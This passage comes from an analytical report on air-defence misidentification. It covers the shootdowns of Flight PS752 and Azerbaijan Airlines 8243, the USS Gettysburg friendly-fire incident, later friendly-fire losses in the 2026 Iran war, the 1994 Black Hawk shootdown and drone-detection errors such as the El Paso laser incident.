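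Iran's final report contains an answer to this. According to Iran International's summary, the report attributes the error, now given as 105 degrees, to the crew moving the launcher about 100 metres. Iran puts that move at 4:54 and says the launcher was then on standby until 6:07. Only four flights left between the move and Flight PS752's departure, and a launcher on standby with its radar off would have detected none of them.

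The Canadian team doubts this because a crew at the highest level of alert is unlikely to have left a launcher inactive for more than an hour. Also, a Tor normally needs realigning only after travelling by trailer with its power off, not after driving 100 metres under its own power. Both points are reasonable inferences from ordinary practice rather than observations of this launcher. However, Iran's version better explains why nobody fired at the four earlier flights, which followed similar paths. If the launcher was on and already misaligned, something must have stopped the operator each time. The Canadian account implies that this may have been an answer from the coordination centre, but there is no public record of such an exchange.

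### One operator or a whole command

Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct beyond the launcher's own actions as outside their task. They did not examine the operator's training or supervision, the rest of the crew's role, or what the coordination centre passed on to launchers. As with the Tornado, a broader account is more useful for preventing a repeat. A commander who puts launchers beside a busy airport has to expect that one crew will make a mistake, and in Tehran the only remaining protection against such a mistake was a single communication link.

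It is unclear why that link failed. Hajizadeh suggested jamming or an overloaded network. An Iranian military prosecutor found no solid support for theories of hacking or disruption, and the Government of Canada considers overload more likely. Overload could mean that the network lacked capacity or that the staff had too many messages to handle. It should have affected other launchers too, though Iran has not reported that it did. The Canadian government also has unconfirmed information that the operator may have trained others on the Tor. If he did, inexperience is a poor explanation for his decision.

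Air defence crews commonly fire two missiles in quick succession and then check the result, but this operator fired one, checked, and then fired another. He was checking whether the target was still flying rather than what it was. The first explosion had cut off the airliner's transponder signals, so by then even a working IFF set would have received no reply. Missile experts told the Canadian team that he could probably have stopped guiding either missile at any moment before it reached the aircraft. It is uncertain whether the second missile did any damage, because the launcher displayed a message that the missile had failed, while video appears to show it exploding.

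The launcher's data recorders, the coordination centre's logs and the crew's testimony could settle several disputed points, but Iran controls all three. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and workers with bulldozers began clearing the crash site within hours, before foreign investigators could examine it. The public also can't check some of Canada's evidence because it is classified, and Canada was preparing a legal claim against Iran when it published its findings. Still, the concessions on planning and permission make those findings more credible than if they had only accused Iran.

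### Proceedings against Iran and the airline

No international court has yet examined Iran's account of the launcher. By 2021 Iranian prosecutors had indicted 10 officials, but Iran had not published their names or the evidence against them. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought two international cases against Iran, but disputes over jurisdiction are still delaying both.

The four states brought the first case to ICAO's council in January 2024. They argue that Iran broke the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, by using weapons against an airliner in flight. In March 2025 the council decided that it could hear the case. *Chronology of Justice*, a record kept by the victims' families at PS752 Justice, reports that Iran's appeal to the International Court of Justice paused the ICAO proceedings and that the four states filed their reply on 27 March 2026.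 In its appeal, published by the International Court of Justice (2025), Iran says its military shot the airliner down by mistake during a heightened alert.

The second case rests on the Montreal Convention of 1971, which deals with attacks on civil aircraft. The four states took that case to the same court in 2023 after failing to agree with Iran on arbitration. Iran objected that the court could not hear it, and in January 2026 the states were still waiting for a hearing date, according to Particle.news' *Canada Marks Six Years Since PS752 With Renewed Push for Accountability*. Iran International wrote in August 2025 that proceedings were also under way at the International Criminal Court, and that families had won a $107 million judgment against Iran in Canada but could not collect it because diplomatic immunity protects Iranian property there.

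Families have had more success against the airline. An Ontario court found Ukraine International Airlines negligent for not properly assessing the risk of flying from Tehran that night, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the ruling. Ukrinform's *Tehran plane crash* reports that this removes a cap of about $180,000 per passenger on the airline's liability. Canada's own investigation stressed that Iran had told airlines nothing about the launchers. That finding and the ruling can both be right, because Iranian media had reported the missile attack hours before the flight left, and an airline could tell from that alone that the danger had grown.

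### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, a Russian missile hit Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, which air traffic controllers had been expecting. The Embraer 190 was flying from Baku to Grozny, the capital of the Russian republic of Chechnya, with 67 people on board. Ukrainian drones had struck Chechnya on 4 and 12 December, and more were attacking Grozny that morning.

About 40 minutes after take-off, the pilots reported that they had lost GPS. They continued towards Grozny, where there was fog. Forty minutes later, passengers heard an explosion, and fragments came through the cabin. The pilots thought it was a bird strike and asked to divert. Their hydraulic system then failed, and they flew across the Caspian Sea towards Aktau in Kazakhstan with little control over the aircraft. It crashed three kilometres from the airport. Thirty-eight people died and 29 survived.

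The fuselage was full of holes, some with pieces of metal still in them. In February 2025 Reuters reported that investigators had found a fragment of a missile from a Pantsir-S, a Russian short-range air defence system, inside the aircraft.

Russia took much longer than Iran to accept responsibility. Three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologised for what he called a tragic incident in Russian airspace and said that air defences had been active, but he did not say that they had hit the airliner. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, accused Russia of trying to hush the matter up. In October 2025 Putin acknowledged that a Russian missile was to blame and suggested that it had exploded several metres from the aircraft. On 15 April 2026 the two countries' foreign ministries announced a settlement that included compensation and attributed the crash to an unintentional strike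 by air defences (Petrova, *Russia and Azerbaijan Agree on Compensation for the AZAL Crash*, 2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later told his Azerbaijani counterpart that they had resolved every question about the crash (Radio Azattyk, *Lavrov*).

The diplomatic dispute is over, but the findings made public so far explain the damage to the aircraft better than the decision to fire. The launch crew may have mistaken the airliner for a drone, or they may have fired at a real drone and the missile exploded when it passed the airliner instead. The word "unintentional" could describe either case. A full video of the crash came out in November 2026, according to daryo's *Full Video of AZAL Plane Crash Released*, but it cannot show what the crew saw on its screen.

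Jamming probably made Flight 8243 harder to recognise. Airliners work out their position from satellite signals and broadcast it to anyone with a suitable receiver. Russian forces jam the satellite signals to throw drones off course, and when the pilots lost GPS, the aircraft's broadcast disappeared too, removing one piece of evidence that it was not a drone. But jamming does not explain the whole failure. An ordinary transponder can answer a radar without GPS, and the pilots were in radio contact with controllers throughout. Russian controllers had some 40 minutes after the GPS failure to tell the air defence units where Flight 8243 was or to send it home, whereas Flight PS752 had been in the air for less than three minutes when the missile was launched.

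### Closing the airspace

Closing the airspace near a launcher protects airliners both from crews that misidentify them and from missiles that go astray after being fired at something else. It is the only remedy that would have protected the airliner at Grozny under every plausible explanation of what happened. Closure also makes any remaining track more likely to be a real threat.

Closing the airspace to departures would also have caused fairly little disruption at Tehran, because aircraft on the ground can wait without needing somewhere else to land. If Iran had stopped departures from the main airport when it attacked the bases in Iraq, it would have delayed nine flights up to 6:12, including PS752. It might have wanted to avoid giving the attack away in advance, but that reason no longer applied once Iranian media announced the launch at 2:27.

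Iran did restrict some airspace. The military had rated the risk of misidentification as very high for flights crossing the Iraqi border, high on four routes in western Iran and low for departures from Tehran. Controllers kept flights off the western routes from about 5:15, three hours after the attack, because, Iran said, there would be too little time to redirect them if the Americans struck back. The Government of Canada answers that an airliner leaving Tehran would have had the same problem, and that by placing launchers near the airport Iran had shown that it considered the area a likely target. The original assessment apparently left out errors by launcher crews, even though it was meant to estimate how likely crews were to misidentify airliners. Iran's military later repeated the assessment with such errors included and still concluded that Flight PS752 had been safe to fly.

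Iranian officials also pointed to their experience of keeping airspace open during the war with Iraq in the 1980s. That experience is weak evidence of safety, because such shootdowns are so rare that a country can run a considerable risk for years before it loses an airliner.

Airlines can avoid airspace that a government has left open, but they need a warning. At 3:40 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned American carriers from Iranian airspace, citing the danger of misidentification. Ukraine was not on the agency's distribution list. Iran's first notice came out at 9:19, three hours after the crash, and did not cover Tehran.

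At Grozny, by contrast, a no-fly zone was reportedly in force around the city that morning, but civil flights continued and Flight 8243 was still trying to land. A closure protects an airliner only if controllers apply it to aircraft already on their way.

### Passing flight data to launch crews

Some governments will keep airports open during an alert, so launch crews need to know which tracks are airliners. Iran's final report describes a military coordination centre that received live civil radar data, including the details of Flight PS752, so that air defence units could recognise airliners. Nothing made public shows that the data reached the launcher. The crew of Vincennes had an airline timetable aboard, but it had not helped them recognise an airliner.

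A live feed of civil flights would be better than a timetable, but it might not have been enough on a misaligned launcher. The feed would have shown an airliner in the south-east, while the operator's radar showed nothing there and an unknown object in the south-west. A hurried operator could have taken this as confirmation that the object was not an airliner. Some countries with older launchers draw civil air routes on the screen, according to the Canadian team, but this has the same weakness, because the airliner would have appeared far outside its route.

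The mismatch could still have exposed the error to someone looking for it. The missing airliner and the unexplained object were at the same distance and height at the same moment, 107 degrees apart. Software that compared the feed with the radar could have found this constant difference, especially after several flights. A coordination officer could have found it by listening to the operator's report, if the operator could reach one. The most robust check would be a device on the launcher that queries civil transponders directly, because the reply comes from the aircraft the radar is pointing at, even if the launcher's recorded heading is wrong.

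The military objection to trusting such data is that an attacker may hide among airliners, as Crowe argued after Flight 655. Farzad Esmaili, who commanded Iran's air defences from 2011 to 2018, said that an Israeli drone once tried to approach the Natanz nuclear site along passenger routes, but that Iran's defences recognised it. This risk is a good reason not to treat every object on an air route as harmless. It is a weaker reason to distrust live flight data, which identifies a particular aircraft at a particular place and time.

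It is not known whether the air-defence crew at Grozny mistook the airliner for a drone or were firing at a drone nearby. In the first case, flight data that labelled the airliner on their screen might have prevented the shot. In the second, they would also have needed a rule against firing with an airliner so close.

### Guidance and rules since 2020

Governments had advice on protecting airliners before both shootdowns. ICAO wrote guidance on dangerous military activity after Flight 655, and Dutch investigators made further recommendations after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. They urged states to close airspace in time and to give airlines early and specific warnings. By 2018, ICAO's definition of a conflict zone included airspace where forces are on heightened alert, even if no fighting has begun. The airspace over Tehran in 2020 and Grozny in 2024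 met that definition.

After the loss of Flight PS752, Canada launched the Safer Skies initiative, which encourages governments and airlines to share information about the dangers that conflicts pose to civil aircraft. Canada also funded a permanent office that watches for new conflicts and issues alerts to civil aircraft. These measures address the failure of an American warning to reach the Ukrainian airline. They don't allow anyone to close another country's airspace, because international law leaves that decision to the country itself. Iran and Russia were both parties to the conflicts near these shootdowns, and each had its own reasons to make life appear normal.

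ICAO has since changed its rules on accident investigations to address conflicts of interest, according to PS752 Justice. The change takes effect on 23 November 2028. It may help the next inquiry reveal more about what a launch crew knew, but it will not keep airliners away from missile launchers.

Iran's civil aviation authority wrote in July 2020 that military measures had made a repeat "improbable". The Government of Canada objected that Iran had never explained what the measures were, so outsiders cannot judge them.

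The drone attacks on Chechnya had been going on since the autumn. After Flight 8243 crashed, airlines suspended flights on their own initiative. Azerbaijan Airlines stopped flying to Grozny and Makhachkala, and two days later to eight more Russian cities. Israel's El Al suspended its flights to Moscow.

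## The USS Gettysburg in 2024 and friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Three days before the Grozny shootdown, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters that were about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. Gettysburg had a much newer version of Aegis than Vincennes, and the jets carried encrypted transponders and a data link that should have kept American ships from shooting at them.

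The Navy published its 152-page investigation report on 4 December 2025, with many passages blacked out. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, gives the most detailed timeline drawn from the report. It quotes the report at length but gives the wrong release date.

### From the strike on Yemen to the second missile

Truman's strike group (the carrier, its aircraft and its escort ships) entered the Red Sea on 14 December 2024 to defend shipping against the Houthis, a Yemeni movement backed by Iran that had been firing missiles and drones at vessels for about a year. Gettysburg joined on 18 December as the ship in charge of the group's air and missile defence. On the evening of 21 December the group launched its first strike on Yemen. The times below are in UTC, three hours behind local time.

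- **18:15.** Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16, the military data network that connects ships and aircraft. The strike aircraft take off two minutes later.
- **20:03.** The strike aircraft report that they have released their weapons. An E-2D, the carrier's radar aircraft, tracks eight more incoming threats, and commanders reassign some of the jets to defend the ships.
- **21:51.** All the strike aircraft are back on the carrier. Defensive patrols, refuelling aircraft and the E-2D remain in the air.
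- **23:23.** Gettysburg detects two tracks coming towards the group.
- **23:24.** The cruiser announces by radio that it is engaging and fires the first missile, in self-defence. It fires the second about 40 seconds later.

The first jet was flying at 300 knots, passing through 2,000 feet, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. The second jet was five nautical miles behind at 5,000 feet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, its crew considered ejecting, but the pilot accelerated and decided to wait one more second. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, which landed safely on the carrier.

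Gettysburg's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. An aircraft landing on a carrier somewhat resembles one because it comes in low and heads for the ships. But an aircraft flying at 300 knots has only half the speed of the Silkworm missile that Iraq fired at allied ships in 1991. Published accounts do not give the speeds and heights on Gettysburg's screens, so it is unclear how obvious the difference was. The crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a possible target but did not fire at it.

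### What the crew could not see

The ship had several ways of recognising a friendly jet, and all of them were faulty or limited that night.

| Source of information | How it could have helped | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 5, the current encrypted form of IFF | The jet's transponder sends a coded reply | Repeated failures, unknown to the crew on watch |
| Link 16 | The jet broadcasts its own position and identity | Frequent dropouts, including about three hours that evening |
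| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | Ships and aircraft combine their radar measurements into one track | Known problems, including IFF replies that did not attach to its tracks |
| The ship's main radar | A long track shows where the jet has been | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed |
| The E-2D | A second radar observes from above | A radar malfunction |

IFF had been failing for at least a week. In Shukla's account, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day, when there should have been none. Five more occurred in the last five hours. The crew cleared them by resetting the equipment but did not report them to the strike group, whose standing orders required every American ship to have fully working IFF.

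The faults were intermittent. Sometimes old replies stayed on the display, and sometimes Mode 5 replies did not appear at all. Such faults can be more dangerous than a complete breakdown, because an operator who sees some aircraft correctly marked as friendly has little reason to doubt the rest.

The crew in the combat information center changed shifts while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know IFF had malfunctioned. Investigators quoted by Marine Corps Times described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were both working.

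Warships commonly restrict their radars around a landing helicopter because the beam can harm people and electronics at close range. Gettysburg's radar had returned to full coverage only shortly before the ship fired. The jets may therefore have appeared as new tracks close to the ships, with no record of the earlier hours of flight that would have identified them as the carrier's own. Cruise missiles also tend to appear late and close because they fly low.

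Some of the crew believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. They also saw no friendly reply on the screen, so they labelled the two tracks "unknown".

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with the failed IFF and faulty E-2D radar that the same article describes, unless it means only that the faults did not excuse the decision to fire.

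### Why the backups did not help

An operator has good reason to suspect a track that gives no reply on two separate systems, provided that both systems work. Suppose that one in 11 tracks is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. Suppose also that a missile never appears as friendly on IFF or the data link, and that each system, when working, independently fails to show a friendly aircraft one time in 20.

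If both systems are working, they would then both fail to identify a friendly aircraft only once in 400 times. When neither identifies a contact as friendly, the odds that it is a missile therefore rise 400-fold, from 1-to-10 to 40-to-1. If a system is down, its failure to identify the contact does not change the odds, because it would not identify a friendly aircraft either.

| Systems actually working | Odds of a missile after silence from both | Probability |
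|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 to 1 | 98% |
| One | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Neither | 1 to 10 | 9% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why it mattered so much that the watchstanders didn't know about the failure. A crew that wrongly believes both systems are working will be 98% sure of something that is only 9% likely, and a third broken system would make them even more confident.

IFF, Link 16 and CEC were also less separate than they looked, because all three feed the ship's combat system, where a software fault can discard good information from more than one of them. According to Business Insider, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment. The problems affected identification, track sharing and weapons coordination.

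Even the last automatic safeguard may have depended on IFF. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on a naval blog, describes an automatic Mode 5 query before every missile launch, which blocks the shot if the target sends a friendly reply. If that is right, the block fails whenever IFF does, and nothing in the firing sequence reveals the failure. Designers could make the system refuse to fire when IFF is down, but on Gettysburg that would have disarmed the ship 11 times a day during a missile campaign. A prominent warning on the captain's display would have left the ship able to fire. It would not have identified the jets, but it would have alerted the captain that the lack of a friendly reply was not evidence that they were hostile.

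### Calls to stop firing

People elsewhere in the strike group had better information. Marine Corps Times reports that at 23:25 the group's lawyer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly forces, on a track that had been labelled a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, monitoring events for the strike group, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. TWZ reported that there was confusion aboard Gettysburg about what the ship was shooting at, and that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Published accounts do not make clear whether the first call came before the second missile launch. To prevent that launch, an order would have had to come within about 40 seconds of the first.

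The group operated by "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior objects. This saves time against real missiles, but the superior's silence counts as approval even if they are confused, busy or not listening. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

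That would be hard for anyone to do in 40 seconds. Requiring the carrier to confirm before the first launch might have been more effective, since a display there showed the friendly symbols and the jet's crew was already talking to the carrier's controllers. But it would also delay firing, and a cruise missile at 600 knots covers ten nautical miles in a minute. Gettysburg had little more than a minute between detecting the tracks and firing.

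The cruiser did not warn its own helicopter either. The helicopter was approaching the deck when the ship fired its first missile, and the flash overwhelmed the aircrew's night-vision goggles. The ship waved the helicopter off to one side and fired again while it was still close.

### Seven days out of 45

Gettysburg was supposed to coordinate the group's defence, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Over the first three months of the deployment, it was with the group on 23% of the days when the carrier flew aircraft. A shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast had already cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. One official told investigators that the group had worked through a list of tasks without time to find out what failed and try something else.

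The cruiser's crew also took no part in planning the strike. Members of the carrier's air wing could not remember anyone from Gettysburg's air defence staff attending the rehearsal meeting. The ship had a few printed slides, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the distances at which fighters should leave a target to the ships' missiles. When commanders reassigned strike jets to defence that night, Gettysburg's captain was surprised and called his superiors to raise concerns.

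Shukla traces part of the problem to the division of command. An officer on Truman controlled the fighters, while Gettysburg controlled the missiles that might hit them. This arrangement can work if the two staffs know each other's plans and have reliable data links, but neither was true here. Shukla argues that, given the known faults, higher command should have imposed tighter control, but nobody did.

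U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to poor integration and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, which means speaking up firmly enough to stop a mistake, even a superior's. The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. As happened with Commander Carlson on USS Sides in 1988, useful knowledge on one ship did not change the decision on another.

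The investigators criticised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, most strongly, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". But they also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor understanding of the situation, which his crew could not help him correct. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group. The Navy had relieved Hodges in January 2025.

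### Software corrections and new training

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies. An officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers, and that the Navy was still working through the software fixes. More than 30 Navy warships had taken part in the sustained fighting, which exposed other faults in the Aegis code. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its centre for surface warfare tactics.

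Fixing the IFF fault addresses one cause of the shootdown on every ship that had the fault. It is harder to judge how much the training helps, because the Navy has given few details. The training would need to cover failed equipment and unfamiliar partners to address what happened on Gettysburg. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes a senior official who could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that might go wrong.

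In March 2025, three months after the shootdown, Navy testers took the cruiser USS Chosin through tracking exercises, some of them with a destroyer on a shared CEC network. The exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and CEC, according to *Aegis Modernization Program*, an assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. DOT&E rated one newer version of Aegis "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability. It also found continuing problems with the main radar and the display system, as it had a year earlier.

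These tests do not measure how often crews misidentify friendly aircraft, and the Chosin trial probably came too early to show the effect of most of the fixes. The office expects to finish its report on this family of Aegis versions in 2027, but it will be classified.

In April 2026, during the war with Iran, Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson said the Navy could now send software improvements to ships at sea much faster. His main example was defence against drones (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). Faster updates should shorten the time a known IFF fault stays in service, but Dickinson gave no figures on mistaken identifications.

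The Associated Press's December 2026 list of recent friendly fire in the region includes no case after the Gettysburg's of an American warship shooting down an American aircraft. This is weak evidence that the remedies work, because American ships had fired at Houthi missiles and drones for about a year before the Gettysburg's mistake without shooting down one of their own jets.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

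The next American jets lost to friendly fire were three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, in the first days of the Iran war. Early commentators blamed a Patriot battery and its software, which seemed plausible after Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003. Later unofficial reports attributed all three losses to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18. If those reports are right, a pilot made the mistake and Patriot's software was not involved.

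US Central Command confirmed only that the three jets were lost to friendly fire. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase that usually suggests ground-based missiles but can include fighters. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that in September data compiled by the Congressional Research Service still listed them as friendly-fire losses. Neither government appears to have published an inquiry by early December 2026.

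Without one, it is impossible to say what the pilot saw or who authorised the shots. A single error of judgement could explain three losses to one fighter. A pilot who has decided that a formation is hostile may attack each aircraft in it, much as Gettysburg fired at the second jet after misidentifying the first.

### Sharing an air picture with allies

Allied air forces need compatible equipment or close coordination to recognise each other's aircraft. A Kuwaiti pilot can identify an American jet as friendly if both aircraft have compatible IFF and current codes, or if the pilot has a data link that carries the jet's position. Otherwise, ground controllers have to know the jet's route and tell the pilot in time. A country's headquarters can know which aircraft are friendly while one of its pilots or missile crews does not.

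Missing IFF codes and poor communications contributed to the loss of the British Tornado in 2003. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. Business Insider reports that the drone survived because a technical fault in the ship's radar kept the missiles from reaching it.

Governments have reasons to limit what they share. Enemies can obtain encrypted codes, and a detailed air picture may reveal a secret mission. One compromise is to tell an ally the positions of friendly aircraft near its defences without disclosing their missions.

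A shared picture can spread mistakes as well. If one unit wrongly labels a track hostile and sends the others only the label, their screens will show the same error. If it also sent the reason for the label, the others could judge how strong the evidence is. "No IFF reply", for example, should count for much less than "seen leaving an enemy airfield".

The equipment is not enough by itself. The ships and aircraft around Truman all belonged to one navy and carried both Mode 5 and Link 16, yet friendly fire still occurred. Allies with different equipment, languages and chains of command have a harder task, so they have even more reason to practise together and report faults at once.

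### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later US Central Command announced its preliminary finding that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It also said that Iran had been launching drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area.

| | Confirmed by officials on the record | Added by unnamed sources |
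|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, March 2026 | Three F-15Es were lost to friendly fire | One Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three |
| Near Hormuz, December 2026 | Incorrect targeting by another American aircraft led the pilot to eject | The other aircraft was also an F-16 |

*US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) attributes the detail about the second F-16 to people familiar with the incident, who said both jets had been defending ships and American forces against missiles and drones. An unnamed official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the downed jet, but *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether anything hit it directly. Iranian officials had blamed another American aircraft before Washington did.

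On the same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire" for all such incidents. The phrase suggests that the attacking pilot chose the wrong target, but it could therefore also cover a missile fired at a real drone that then homed in on the F-16. Better identification would help in the first case, while the second would call for more distance between friendly jets and the drones they are shooting at. The full investigation is still under way.

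### The Black Hawk helicopters, 1994

Investigators know far more about an earlier mistake by American fighter pilots. On 14 April 1994, in daylight and clear weather, two US Air Force F-15Cs shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected Iraq's Kurds. An Air Force accident board reconstructed the events, and Scott Snook, an Army officer, analysed them in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

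1. The lead pilot detected a slow, low-flying contact and reported it to an AWACS, the large radar aircraft that controlled traffic in the zone. A controller answered that he saw nothing there.
2. The pilot checked two forms of IFF. The helicopters were using the unencrypted code for flights outside the zone, so that check failed. The encrypted check showed a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing.
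3. He flew past the helicopters and identified them as Hinds, Soviet-built attack helicopters that Iraq operated. His wingman also flew past and reported seeing two helicopters. The leader took this as confirmation that they were Hinds, which the wingman later said he had not meant.
4. Each pilot fired one missile, about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

The pilots had expected no friendly aircraft to be in the zone before them, and their flight schedule did not list the helicopters. They were therefore classifying aircraft even more simply than a Patriot computer does, since they had reason to think any helicopter they met was probably Iraqi. Their visual check was also coarse. The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks on stub wings, and at several hundred knots they could look like Hinds, which have stub wings for weapons.

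The wingman had heard the leader call the helicopters Hinds before looking at them, so the second look was not an independent check. The AWACS crew could have provided one. They had spoken to the helicopter crews earlier that morning, and their screens showed the helicopters' IFF replies shortly before the attack. But different controllers handled the helicopters and the fighters, on different radio frequencies, and nobody warned the fighter pilots.

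The F-15 pilots made this mistake without the two pressures that explain much of what went wrong in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases. No computer had classified the helicopters as hostile, and the helicopters were not threatening them. The pilots could have followed the helicopters for longer or asked the AWACS crew a direct question. More time and visual checks by people therefore help only if people use them to look for evidence that they are wrong.

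Snook's explanation is "practical drift", the slow movement of everyday practice away from written rules. Army helicopters had routinely entered the zone before the fighters, and their crews had long used the same code inside and outside it. Each habit was convenient and caused no trouble for years, until the fighter pilots relied on rules that the helicopter crews no longer followed. The repeated, unreported resets of the IFF equipment on Gettysburg look like the same process, over days or weeks instead of years.

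After the shootdown, commanders tightened the rules of engagement, and the Army painted white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades so that pilots could recognise them from above. A court-martial acquitted the one AWACS officer it tried. American fighters shot down no other friendly helicopters in the zone before the patrols ended in 2003. That is encouraging, but the patrols had also gone three years without such an accident before 1994, while the habits that led to it were forming.

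## Drone defences that confuse drones, balloons and friendly aircraft

A defender usually sees a small drone as a dot on a radar screen or a few pixels in a camera image, so painted stripes like those on the Black Hawks would be of little use. In February 2026 US border agents fired a laser at an object that officials later described as a party balloon, and about two weeks later soldiers shot down one of the border agency's drones. Two years earlier, a crew at a base in Jordan had failed to react to an attack drone, which killed three American soldiers.

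### Why small drones are hard to recognise

The distance at which a radar can detect an object depends on the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects the signal. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so

maximum range ∝ (radar cross-section)^(1/4).

A small quadcopter might have a radar cross-section of 0.01 square metres, compared with about 1 square metre for a small fighter. A radar that detects the fighter at 100 km would detect the drone at only about 32 km, or less if the drone flies low behind hills or buildings.

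A bird can produce a radar echo similar to a drone's and fly at a similar speed. Radars built to find aircraft often filter out slow objects to keep birds and cars off the screen, and the filter can remove drones as well. If operators relax it, they have to distinguish the drones from the birds themselves. Balloons can also be mistaken for drones. Many party balloons are made of Mylar, a plastic film with a thin metal coating, so they reflect radar well for their size, and in a breeze they move about as fast as a slow drone.

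Newer defences combine several sensors. Some radars measure the small frequency shifts that spinning rotor blades add to an echo, which neither a gliding bird nor a balloon produces. Radio detectors pick up the link between a drone and its pilot. The lack of a signal is weak evidence that an object is harmless, because a drone can fly a programmed route without a link. Daylight and thermal cameras can show an object's shape and heat, but they work poorly in fog and usually follow one object at a time. Software trained on labelled examples then assigns the track, signal or image to the category it fits best.

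Accuracy figures for drone-detection software usually come from prepared datasets, and they tend to fall as the categories become finer. Al-Sa'd and colleagues, in *RF-based drone detection and identification using deep learning approaches* (2019), recorded the radio signals of three drone models and trained neural networks on them. The software could tell whether a drone was present with 99.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 84.5% when it also had to identify the model, and to 46.8% when it had to recognise what the drone was doing, such as hovering or recording video. The researchers tested the software on other parts of the same recordings, so these figures probably overstate how well it would identify an unfamiliar drone in a noisy city. They also didn't test whether it could tell whose drone it was, which is what the soldiers in Texas got wrong.

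### A laser near El Paso's airport

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had good reason to expect drones near El Paso, because Mexican cartels use them to carry drugs and watch border agents. Officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, according to the Associated Press's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026).

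The laser belonged to the Army. *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example Of Drone Defense* (Altman, 2026) explains that federal law lets the military defend its installations and missions against drones but gives it no general power to police domestic airspace. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice have limited powers to protect certain sites. This is largely why CBP, part of Homeland Security, became involved.

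Accounts of the shot differ. On 11 February a Trump administration official said cartel drones had entered American airspace and the Defense Department had disabled them. DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* (2026) repeats that account but also cites several sources who said CBP personnel had fired, after training from the military's border task force. An official told NPR (2026) that CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone with the Pentagon's permission, and that the object now appeared to have been a Mylar party balloon. The Associated Press also names CBP as the operator but reports that the laser did not hit a target. Its *Laser incident that caused El Paso airspace closure was 'joint agency' mission* (2026) reports that Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, called it a "joint agency" mission.

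Most of the evidence suggests that CBP was the operator. The balloon account is less certain because it comes from unnamed officials and the administration has treated the incident as classified. The official who blamed cartel drones may have been repeating what the operators first believed, much as Crowe did when he described Flight 655 as a diving aircraft.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was assessing whether the laser could endanger passing aircraft. It had warned the Pentagon that it would have to close the airspace if it did not get enough time and information. Late on 10 February it announced a ten-day closure around El Paso, but lifted it after about eight hours, when the White House intervened. Airlines cancelled 14 flights, and medical evacuation flights had to use Las Cruces, 45 miles away, according to DroneXL (2026).

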